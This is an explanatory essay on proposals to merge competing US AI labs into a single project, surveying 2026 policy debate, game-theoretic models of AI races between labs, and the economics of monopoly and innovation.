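# Merging rival US AI labs into one project or keeping them in competition

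## The proposal to merge American AI labs

A handful of competing American companies build the world's most capable AI systems. At the end of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had the strongest public models; Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon also train large models. For years some people, including a few inside these companies, have suggested that the companies stop competing and work as a single project. They hope this would end the race between the companies and let researchers pool their work on safety. Others reply that rivals keep a check on each other, that one project would be a single point of failure, and that it would leave decisions about a very powerful technology to too few people.

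Such companies are called frontier labs because they train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model does its tasks well. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies that file has the model, which is why theft comes up so often in this debate. Training and everyday use both require compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. Alignment is the effort to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend, and the methods for it are still imperfect. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Superintelligence usually refers to systems well beyond human ability.

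The labs compete for customers and for the good researchers and compute they need to win them, both of which are scarce. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a report that Meta hired one man away from Apple with a pay package of more than $200 million. In *Our principles* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, concedes that it looks weird for his company to be "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small".

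The labs also compete to be first. If AI systems take over much of the work of improving AI systems, a small lead might grow into a lasting one, and no lab wants to be behind if that happens. This domestic race is different from the race between the United States and China, though politicians often conflate the two. Felstead, a lawyer, treats it as a collective action problem. All the labs would be better off if they all took more time over safety, but a lab that slows down alone loses ground, so each keeps going.

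### What a merger could mean

People mean quite different things by merging the labs. Broadly, a merger is any arrangement that puts the frontier work of rival US labs under one management, private or governmental. If all the labs joined, the result would be a single project.

The loosest proposals are for a joint safety venture, in which the labs stay separate and share only part of their safety work. Under the options Felstead lists, labs could test each other's models, tell each other about incidents and near misses, share compute for safety research, build models together only for evaluations, write common standards, or agree to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. Some of this already happens. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that funds outside safety research. xAI is not on Felstead's list of members.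 In March 2025 the Forum announced an information-sharing agreement among its members, though Felstead found very few public details of how the sharing works. He expects the labs to keep competing over products, and he wants the government to reassure them that cooperating on safety will not bring an antitrust suit.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposes a tougher version, in which the government would force lab leaders into a joint public-private venture overseen by officials from the Department of Energy or a civilian agency. The venture would begin by sorting research into tiers, like the safety levels of biological laboratories. Companies could continue work in the lowest tier without interference, and that tier would include nearly all the commercial work of the time. The labs would therefore still compete for customers while cooperating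 on the dangerous research. How close this comes to a merger depends on how much research officials place above the lowest tier, and they would have to keep moving that boundary as models improved.

In an ordinary corporate merger, one lab buys another or two combine under one board, and the state's only role is antitrust review. The merger fully combines those two firms but leaves the other labs racing, and it isn't obvious that a race among five would be any less intense than a race among six.

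In a state-ordered consolidation, the government brings the leading teams together by statute, contract or emergency power, and puts someone in charge. This is what most people picture when they invoke the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War.

Public ownership probably shouldn't be on such lists, though it tends to come last, as the tightest form of merger. Who owns the labs is a separate question from how many managements run them. A government, like a pension fund, can hold shares in several companies that continue to compete with each other, and private shareholders can own a monopoly.

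| | Several labs, each with its own management | One management |
|---|---|---|
| **Private owners** | The position in late 2026 | A corporate merger, or a joint venture that the state orders and companies run |
| **Public owners, in part or whole** | Federal shares in several rival labs | A government project on the Manhattan model |

Most proposals by politicians in 2026 belong in the lower left-hand cell, whereas the dispute about merging concerns the right-hand column. The two are connected, because a government that owned half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic could push them to merge far more easily than one that owned neither.

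### Where the idea came from

OpenAI made an early version of this proposal in its 2018 charter. It worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. This amounts to a promise to merge if OpenAI was losing, but it was always a weak one, because OpenAI would decide whether the rival was safety-conscious, estimate the odds, and leave the details to case-by-case agreements.

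It is unclear whether OpenAI still stands by the promise. Its website still carried the charter in June 2026, but on 26 April Altman had published five new principles. The next day, Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) pointed out that they contain nothing about stepping aside. Altman now expects only "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems, and his first principle is to resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few". In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said those five principles guide its work. Most likely, the company has let the promise lapse without formally withdrawing it.

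Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has compared a merger of AI labs to the Manhattan Project. At a conference in Washington, sometime before he gave up the chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee in January 2025, he wondered aloud whether national security called for merging OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and perhaps Amazon. America, he said, had not had "three Manhattan Projects, we had one". No bill followed. If anything, the programme he set out on the Senate floor in July 2026 favours competition. *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) lists "promoting competition and safety" as one of its four priorities.

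In a long 2024 memo, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that by 2026 or 2027 people in the Pentagon and Congress would be asking whether the country needed a government-led AGI programme. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* quotes his prediction that, sometime between late 2026 and 2028, a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and "The Project will be on". A single core team implies some kind of merger. Aschenbrenner was describing what he thought would happen "whether we like it or not", not quite arguing that it should. At the start of December 2026, early in that period, the US government had announced no such project.

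In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The proposal is unclear about whether AI labs would merge. Its name suggests a single laboratory, but the commission also asked for multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, which the government could sign without merging them. Some people may support the proposal because it is open to both readings.

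The forecast quickly drew replies. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* objects that Aschenbrenner's premises would apply equally well to other militarily important technologies that the state never took over. *Soft Nationalization* argues that AI already involves more than $1 trillion of private money and tens of thousands of people, so a new Manhattan Project is unrealistic and government control will more likely grow gradually. In March 2025, Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against Manhattan Project style super intelligent AI race* reported opposition from within the industry as well.

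The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also held a forecasting workshop with six professional forecasters and five policy experts. The participants doubted that the government could manage AI development directly, since the talent works at private firms, but they saw a gap in those firms' defences against espionage. Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, concluded from this in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) that a second Manhattan Project was not feasible. He preferred the model of the Covid vaccine programme, in which the state sets targets, pays for some of the work and coordinates firms that remain separate. Eleven people's doubts about what a government could easily do can't establish that a single project is infeasible, and they are little evidence of whether it would be safer.

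### Where policy stood in 2026

Nationalisation became an ordinary political issue through a dispute over contract terms. Early in the year the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's systems, including for surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The administration then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. In March six Democratic senators wrote to xAI, OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon's cloud division and Microsoft AI about those companies' dealings with the Pentagon (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Supporters of competition can point out that a private lab was able to refuse the government, which the managers of a government project could hardly have done. Supporters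 of a merger can reply that the Pentagon had other labs to turn to.

That same month Altman said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", as quoted in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. According to Futurism, he added that nationalisation did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory".

By June the discussion had moved to public shareholdings, which would leave the labs as competitors. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, proposed that the public take half the stock of the big AI companies and hold it in a sovereign wealth fund. Altman asked for a meeting with him, and Hajdari (2026) observed that Altman, Sanders and Donald Trump all now wanted the public to have a stake and disagreed only about its size. On 5 June Trump told reporters that the government might take equity in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and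 xAI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, treated this as an endorsement of Sanders's logic. The size of the stake being discussed for OpenAI was much smaller, about 5% according to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), a hostile account.

Replies also came from Trump's own side. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the Sanders plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Adam Thierer gave the fullest free-market answer in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He separates "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright government ownership of the companies, from a "soft" kind, meaning equity stakes and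 profit-sharing partnerships, and rejects both. He sees markets as a process of discovery in which firms try different ideas and the churn reveals which ones work. Once the government is a co-owner, he argues, officials have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches go ahead. He would deal with the risks through broad taxes and general regulation.

Thierer's argument is stronger against a single project than against a small government shareholding. The managers of a single project would have to choose among technical approaches that separate labs now try in parallel. A government that owned 5% of OpenAI might only collect dividends, so his objection to a shareholding also depends on the claim that the government could not resist meddling. That claim is plausible enough, given the Pentagon's conduct towards Anthropic.

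The left was also divided. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argued for going beyond the half stake proposed by Senator Sanders. In the same magazine that month, another contributor's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) described AI as a weapon for cheapening labour, whoever owns the shares. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Schneier and Nathan Sanders wanted public ownership as a fallback if investors lost faith. They noted that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic set out to escape the commercial incentives that later captured them.

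The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) made the most drastic call in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Many readers took it for a bailout, thinking of cases like the French nationalisations of the 1980s, in which the state paid owners generously. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) clarified that he would pay the owners nothing and would use the Defense Production Act as the lever. He sees this as a question of sovereignty, of whether the public or a few rich men control something he compares to a weapon of mass destruction. Sovereignty alone doesn't settle whether a government that had seized several labs should then run them as one.

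In November the administration was preparing a list of AI "national champions". *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'* (Stan, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the plan covers more than two dozen companies, including direct competitors. It is meant to help them sell bundles of American chips, models and other products abroad against Chinese offers, and would not require any of them to merge. The phrase "national champions" usually suggests one favoured firm per industry, an approach the AI Now Institute has criticised on the grounds that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a country more competitive.

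The heads of the two best-known independent labs want limits without a merger. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They also wrote that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". The same day, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a "speed limit" on AI development, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). A binding limit that applied equally to separate labs would be a common rule, the main alternative to merging them.

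### What each side has to show

The case for a single project depends on several factual questions. The first is whether racing makes labs less careful, and if so, whether care improves as the number of racers falls or only once no rivals remain. The second is whether the managers of a single project would spend the time they gained on safety or hurry anyway because of China. The third is how much the labs now lose by doing their alignment work separately and keeping part of it secret. The fourth is whether one set of weights at one secured site is harder to steal than five sets at five sites, given that a thief needs to succeed only once in either case.

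Defenders of competition have as much to prove as supporters of a merger. They need to establish whether rivals in practice catch each other's mistakes or mostly copy each other's shortcuts, how a monopoly would affect prices and access, and how much more easily a small group, inside the project or in government, could use the one system that mattered for its own ends. That last concern was an important reason why Forethought, a research group, tentatively opposed a single project.

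If monopolists innovate less, a merger would slow AI down. Thierer would count that as a loss, while anyone who thinks the labs are moving too fast would see it as the reason to merge. A merger also has to be better than other alternatives to the present race, such as a common rule for all the labs. Could such a rule provide most of the safety while leaving power spread among several labs, and would the labs obey it?

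## Mathematical models of a race between labs

The case for merging the labs starts from the claim that racing makes them less careful, and for more than a decade researchers have tried to work out when that claim holds. They model the race as a game in which each lab chooses the speed or level of precaution that serves its interests best, given what its rivals do. The game is in a Nash equilibrium when no lab could do better by changing only its own choice. To see what a merger would do, researchers solve the game again with fewer labs. The models show which assumptions are needed to conclude that fewer racers means less risk. Finding out how dangerous AI is, and whether real managers behave as the models assume, takes experiments and observation.

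### Winning by cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the first model of this kind, came from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in a journal in 2016. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, ranging from 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins to 1 if it finds losing as bad as a disaster.

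The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All teams then choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one of them trims its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. Against that, it adds ε to the chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. The two balance when

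s = μ/(en)

Each team sets its safety level at μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. Below full safety, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which rises with the number of teams. A team in a crowded field seldom wins, so it seldom suffers the consequences of its own recklessness, but a slightly better score still improves its chance of winning by as much as it would in a smaller field.

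If each team knows its own capability, the most capable team always wins, and weaker teams cut more corners. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the top team wins again, but its safety level now depends on its lead over the runner-up. A team with a comfortable lead can afford full precautions, and a team with a rival close behind can't. Setting μ = 2 and *e* = 1 in the formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

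| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A single team has no rivals, so it has no reason to skimp on safety. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that encouraging groups to merge would be the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams.

Extra teams can also lower the risk in the model, when capabilities are private and matter a great deal. In that case only weak teams gamble on safety, and the best of many teams is unlikely to be weak. This gives little support to competition, because at an enmity of one half, five teams become safer than two only once μ, the importance of capability, passes about 3.8, and by then the risk is down to about 5%.

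The result about information is less robust than the one about numbers. In this model, the highest score wins by any margin, and only the winner's AI can do harm. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models races between states in which a small lead improves the odds of winning but does not guarantee it. In these races, public knowledge of everyone's capabilities is less risky than private knowledge, except when small leads are nearly decisive. States race less hard when they learn they are far apart, but they cut precautions sharply when they learn they are close. The race also becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more relative to the winner's. Assuming that losers can also do harm probably fits AI labs better than the original assumption, since a lab in third place still trains and runs very powerful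 models.

### Splitting the same resources among more firms

Adding a team to the Oxford model also adds effort, so the model is a poor description of splitting up a merged lab, which would only divide existing resources. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead holds the industry's total resources fixed and divides them among more or fewer firms. Each firm splits its share between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays arrival. With more firms, a larger share of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe when it does. In this model, a merger could make AGI safer by shifting some of the industry's existing people and chips from speed to safety.

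The model also has a critical market size. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is smaller than this, but in a larger market they race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so while the others are racing, firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

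Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached much the same conclusion with only two players. In the model, the winner takes almost everything, and a catastrophe costs both players equally. When a player compares deploying now with waiting, the catastrophe appears on both sides and cancels out. Making it worse therefore deters neither player, and it widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss. Tan would close that region by making developers liable for the harm or by having the winner share the prize. A merger is an extreme way of sharing the prize, though Tan does not vary the number of players.

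Nobody knows the critical size for the real industry, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments. In their model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it improves safety below the critical size and reduces it above. When there are few firms, they can spend the extra money on safety as well as speed. The same federal compute programme might therefore make a two-firm industry safer and a crowded one less safe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found merit in adding a cautious public lab to the race without merging the private labs into a single project. According to UChicago Harris, such a lab could lead private competitors to behave more carefully too.

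### Rivals who can react

In the Oxford model, each team makes one choice and cannot change it later. Real labs watch each other and adjust, and two papers by Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia suggest that this makes a large difference.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The danger comes from pushing the technology forward and ends when both have stopped. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the technology ends up between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is where a monopolist would stop. The ceiling is where a firm would stop if it believed, over-optimistically, that its rival was about to stop. Neither firm goes past the ceiling, because each knows that if it stops there, the other will see this and prefer to stop too. In one of the paper's worked examples,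 where better technology lowers the firms' costs, the floor is 0.511 and the ceiling is 0.588, so two competing firms advance the technology at most 15% further than a monopolist would. The argument for the ceiling extends to any number of firms.

That would make a merger seem like a lot of trouble for a small gain, but the result depends on each firm seeing its rival stop. If the firms learn of a stop too slowly, or trust too little in each other's rationality, there is also an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Two labs that can't observe each other may therefore be in much more danger than five labs that can.

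Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the later paper, allow firms to slow down, pause and start again. Meanwhile a safety threshold, which stands for things like the state of alignment research, rises at a steady speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's technology stays at or below the threshold, and more danger the further it gets above. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which they boil down to one number, the effective hazard:

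- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race.
- Between that and (1 − g)α, either racing or pacing (keeping level with the safety threshold) can be an equilibrium.
- Above (1 − g)α, an all-out race is no longer an equilibrium, and pacing still is.

Their paper does not model a merger, but its results suggest the likely effect of one. In the middle range, both firms earn more if both pace, but a firm that slows down alone loses its lead. In one example, a leader that waits for its rival earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, against 0.3448 if it keeps racing. A merged firm would not face this dilemma and would pace. In the low range, both firms earn more by racing, so a merged firm would also have a commercial reason to race, whatever the risk to everyone else. In the high range, the firms can pace without merging. A merger therefore does the most good when the danger is moderate and the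 two firms can't settle on pacing by themselves.

Secrecy can keep labs from settling on pacing, in which each slows down on the understanding that the other will too. Labs use their newest models internally before releasing them, and a firm whose progress stays hidden for long enough can build a lasting lead before its rival notices. In much of the middle range, this makes pacing unsustainable once the delay before a rival notices passes a certain length. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten this delay. Information about rivals therefore reduces the danger in this model, whereas it increases the danger in the Oxford model, because a team there that learns its rival is close can only cut more corners.

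Their result also differs from Tan's. In their model a worse hazard makes restraint easier to sustain, while in Tan's it doesn't affect the timing. The difference depends on what happens when one lab holds back. If its rival will deploy regardless, holding back prevents nothing. But if the leading lab determines how dangerous things are, and the others would stop when it stopped, the size of the catastrophe is a strong reason for it to stop. Tan's model probably describes the position of a lab in fifth place, but may not describe the leader's.

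### Gan's model

Unlike the papers above, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, tries to estimate how much slower or safer AI development would be with fewer labs. It models a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends a fixed 5% of its compute on safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers.

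The more a lab spends on capability research, the earlier its finish date *T*. Going slower gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also keeps dangerous models in use for longer at each level. In Gan's main case the first effect is larger, so delay makes the takeoff safer.

Each lab then maximises

payoff = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + pΠ)

*H* is the hazard added up over the whole takeoff and averaged across the labs, where the hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The probability that the takeoff ends without a catastrophe is then e^(−H). The second factor discounts later payoffs at *r* = 0.25% a month. *B* is the value of the business that every lab keeps if there is no catastrophe. Π is an extra prize for the commercial leader, which Gan sets at three times *B*, and *p* is the lab's chance of winning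 it. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a given rival by e^κ. With κ = 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies those odds by about 2.5, so a lab a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins with probability 55%, compared with one third if all three were level.

Now suppose a lab is wondering whether to take one more month. Call the hazard that this month would remove *V*, the value of a month. In a race between *N* equal labs, each lab produces only one *N*th of the industry's hazard, so its own delay removes only V/N. The delay costs it *r* in discounting, and it also costs it some of its chance at the prize, which comes to κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB) divided by *N*. Setting benefit equal to cost and multiplying through by *N* gives

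V = Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB)

A lab keeps slowing down as long as another month removes more hazard than the threshold on the right-hand side. Each further month removes less hazard than the one before, so a high threshold leads the lab to stop slowing early and race. With three labs, the first term is 0.75% and the second, which comes from the contest for the prize, is 7.5%, so the threshold is 8.25% a month.

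A rule that sets the same pace for every lab changes both terms. When all labs slow down together, the full hazard reduction counts and no lab's odds of winning change. The condition becomes V = r, a threshold of 0.25%, which is 33 times lower.

| | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four racing labs | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
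| Three racing labs | 8.25 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | – | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Gan took the 75% and the 18 months as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumed that racing labs spend half of their compute on capability research, and chose κ so that three labs would do so. Gan calls these numbers illustrative. The model's contribution is to show how the results shift when something else changes, such as the number of labs, but those shifts also depend on the starting numbers. If the takeoff lasted less than about 13 months, no value of κ would reproduce the assumed race. If nobody learned anything from safety research, delay would only add exposure, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down.

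The results depend most on the assumed starting level of danger. Gan also runs the model with a 25% probability of catastrophe for three racing labs. A common rule then lowers the probability to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case. The racing hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under the common rule. Gan gives no two-lab result for this case, but the formula puts the two-lab hurdle at roughly 1.1%. The calibration fails when the starting probability is below about 11.8%. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5 to 10%, so these numbers are of little use to anyone who shares the typical researcher's view of the danger.

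### One lab or a common rule

Setting *N* = 1 in the formula shows what a single project would do if it had no rival anywhere. The lab produces all of the hazard, so it takes all of it into account, and it wins the prize no matter when it finishes. The contest term vanishes and the condition becomes V = r, the same as for the common rule. The sole lab would take 69 months and run a 6% risk.

In this model, separate labs under a binding rule achieve the same safety as a merged project. But each lab would still have an incentive to break the rule, which holds it to a hurdle of 0.25% when its private hurdle is 8.25%. A lab that sped up in secret would improve its odds. A single project avoids this problem because there is no other lab that could break the rule. The choice between a merger and a rule therefore depends on whether inspectors could catch a cheating lab in time, and on how much one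 minds having only one lab.

Voluntary restraint is a poor substitute for either. If one of three labs adopts the common rule's pace by itself, the other two cut research only from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. A milder pledge, to spend 10% of compute on research, brings the risk to 68% if one lab makes it and 52% if all three do. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, because in their model competitors respond to a credible commitment by slowing down too. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize, and at the baseline values the other labs don't respond if one lab slows down slightly.

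A rule could also set safety effort rather than pace. If every lab had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the labs would race harder, which would cancel part of the benefit. The risk would be 53.6%, almost the same as if the number of labs fell from three to two. For similar reasons, Gan expects no slowing from the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed. Making the contest half as decisive, so that a head start counts for less, would reduce the risk slightly more, to 49%. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, though, labs publish late, and foreign rivals also read what they publish.

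In the table, merging the labs or binding them reduces the risk to 6% only if whoever is in charge accepts a takeoff of almost six years. If they will accept no more than 12 months of delay, the risk is 47%, barely lower than with two labs racing at full speed. A government that merged the labs and then rushed them would lose most of the merger's safety benefit.

### When the merger leaves a rival

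Gan's formula can be applied to particular mergers, though Gan does not do this. With three American labs and one equally strong foreign lab that wants the same prize, there are four entrants and the risk is 81%. If we ignore any reaction from China, merging the three American labs leaves two entrants, which lowers the risk to 53% and lengthens the takeoff from 14.6 months to 27.7. That is a substantial improvement, but the risk is still far above the 6% for a lab without rivals. The figures are the same if the remaining rival is an American company that stayed out of the merger.

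Merging only some of the labs may have no effect. In Gan's baseline, labs race as hard as the model allows whether there are five or four of them, putting 95% of compute into capability research, so a merger from five labs to four would change neither the speed nor the risk.

A second calculation concerns where the hazard comes from. In the main version, the industry's total hazard at a given pace is the same however many labs there are. Going from three labs to two then helps mainly because each lab bears half of the total instead of a third. But perhaps each lab brings its own hazard, which disappears if the lab does. Gan gives the formula for this case too:

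V = 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)Π/(Π + NB)

The hurdle is again 8.25% a month with three labs, and 7.5% with two. Removing one lab barely changes the incentive to hurry. Each remaining lab has one fewer rival to take the prize from, but the prize is a larger part of what it stands to gain.

The risk still falls in this version because there is one fewer dangerous project. Even if the two remaining labs kept spending 50% on research, they would produce two thirds of the original hazard, and the probability of catastrophe would be about 60%. With a single lab, the hurdle drops to 0.75%, the takeoff lasts about 55 months, and the risk is around 4%. In both versions, most of the benefit comes from removing the last competitor. This version is closer to the truth if the danger lies in separate mistakes at separate companies, since each lab then adds its own risk. The other is closer if the danger lies in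 reaching a certain level of capability before anyone knows how to control it, because the number of labs at that level then hardly matters.

### The merged lab itself

The models are crudest in how they represent a merged lab. When Gan goes from three labs to two, each remaining lab keeps the compute it had, so the experiment represents the closure of a lab. A merger would pool the chips. Gan's equation for arrival dates implies that one lab with the compute of three, and the same 50% research share, would finish the takeoff in about 12.5 months instead of 18. The merged lab would have much less reason to hurry but would be able to move faster, which is worrying if the pressure comes from somewhere other than commercial rivals.

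All of these papers also treat each lab as a single decision-maker. But people who had spent years competing at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would presumably keep competing inside a merged project, for compute and for the chance to have their approach chosen. A team that wants the project to train its model may cut corners for much the same reasons a company does. A merger would lower the risk as much as the equations imply only if the project's managers could suppress that rivalry.

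Delay also does little harm in Gan's model. In the main results, waiting 69 months lowers the labs' payoff only through discounting, at about 3% a year, and counts as no loss to anyone else, because the payoff omits what customers gain from better AI and what they pay for it. It would also omit the harm to customers if a single lab charged more or offered less. But the payoff omits catastrophic losses to people outside the labs too, and counting those would justify more caution than even the common rule provides.

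The largest omission from both models is the power the winner would gain. In Gan's model, the catastrophe is an AI that escapes its developers' control. In the Oxford model, the winner's AI either works or causes a disaster, and the model includes how much the teams mind losing to each other (enmity) but not how much the public minds who wins. A single project whose AI worked perfectly and did whatever its managers wanted would therefore count as a complete success in both models, even if the managers used it to stay in charge indefinitely.

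## Economic theory: what a merger does to innovation, prices and access

Models of the race between labs mostly leave out customers. Economists who study innovation start with customers, because a firm's expected earnings from a better product depend on what it already sells and who else is selling. Their theories are fairly clear that a merged private lab would charge more, but much less clear about whether it would innovate more slowly, which economists have debated for over 80 years.

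### The replacement effect

The best-known argument that monopoly slows innovation comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow. His *Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) compares a monopolist that finds a cheaper way to make its product with an outside inventor who licenses the same invention to a competitive industry.

Suppose an AI service costs $60 a month per customer to run. It would have 100,000 customers if it were free, and it loses 1,000 of them for each dollar added to the monthly price. Competing firms push the price down to $60, serve 40,000 customers in total and make no profit. A monopolist charges $80, serves 20,000 customers and makes a profit of $400,000 a month.

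Now someone finds a way to run the service for $10. The monopolist lowers its price to $55, serves 45,000 customers and makes $2,025,000, which is $1,625,000 more than before. In the competitive industry, the inventor charges the firms a royalty of $45 per customer. The price is again $55, but the inventor gains the full $2,025,000. The monopolist gains less because part of its new profit only replaces the profit it already made, which economists call the replacement effect. If *P* and *P′* are the monopoly profits before and after a large invention, the monopolist gains *P′ − P* and the inventor gains *P′*.

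The gap can never exceed the monopolist's old profit, here $400,000. For minor inventions, the gap is smaller in dollars but larger relative to the monopolist's gain. If the invention only lowered the running cost to $40, the monopolist would gain $500,000 and the inventor $800,000. For the smallest savings, the inventor gains twice as much as the monopolist, because the monopolist serves half as many customers as a competitive market would.

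Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent. He regarded a temporary monopoly, which newcomers can challenge with their own inventions, as closer to competition. A merged American lab with strong Chinese rivals would therefore have more reason to innovate than Arrow's monopolist, unless its customers couldn't buy from those rivals.

The replacement effect also depends on a firm having profits to protect. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, described a market in which the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. Labs in that position have little profit to lose when they release a new model. A merger would create the profits that weaken a monopolist's incentive to innovate. A government project that didn't seek profits would avoid this effect, but its officials would have to decide how much research to pay for without a market to guide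 them. Arrow thought governments should finance more research than firms do, but admitted that the right amount was very hard to work out.

Arrow's finding that a monopolist has less reason to innovate concerned an invention that made an existing product cheaper. *Product Innovation Incentives* (Chen and Schwartz, 2013) models new products and finds that a monopolist can have more reason to innovate than a newcomer facing the old product's seller, provided that the new product is better than the old one. A monopolist can price its old product to steer customers to the new one, whereas a newcomer has to compete with the old product. New frontier models are usually better than the ones they replace, so this is a serious limit on Arrow's argument.

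### Schumpeter and the inverted U

Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that market power encourages innovation, because a firm with weak competitors can keep the profits from its inventions. In the example, if every firm could copy the $10 method at once, the price would drop to $10 and ninety thousand customers would use the service, but the inventor would earn nothing and so would have no reason to do the research. Arrow also saw an advantage in size. Research is risky and hard to insure, since an insured inventor has less reason to succeed, but a large company can insure itself by running many small projects.

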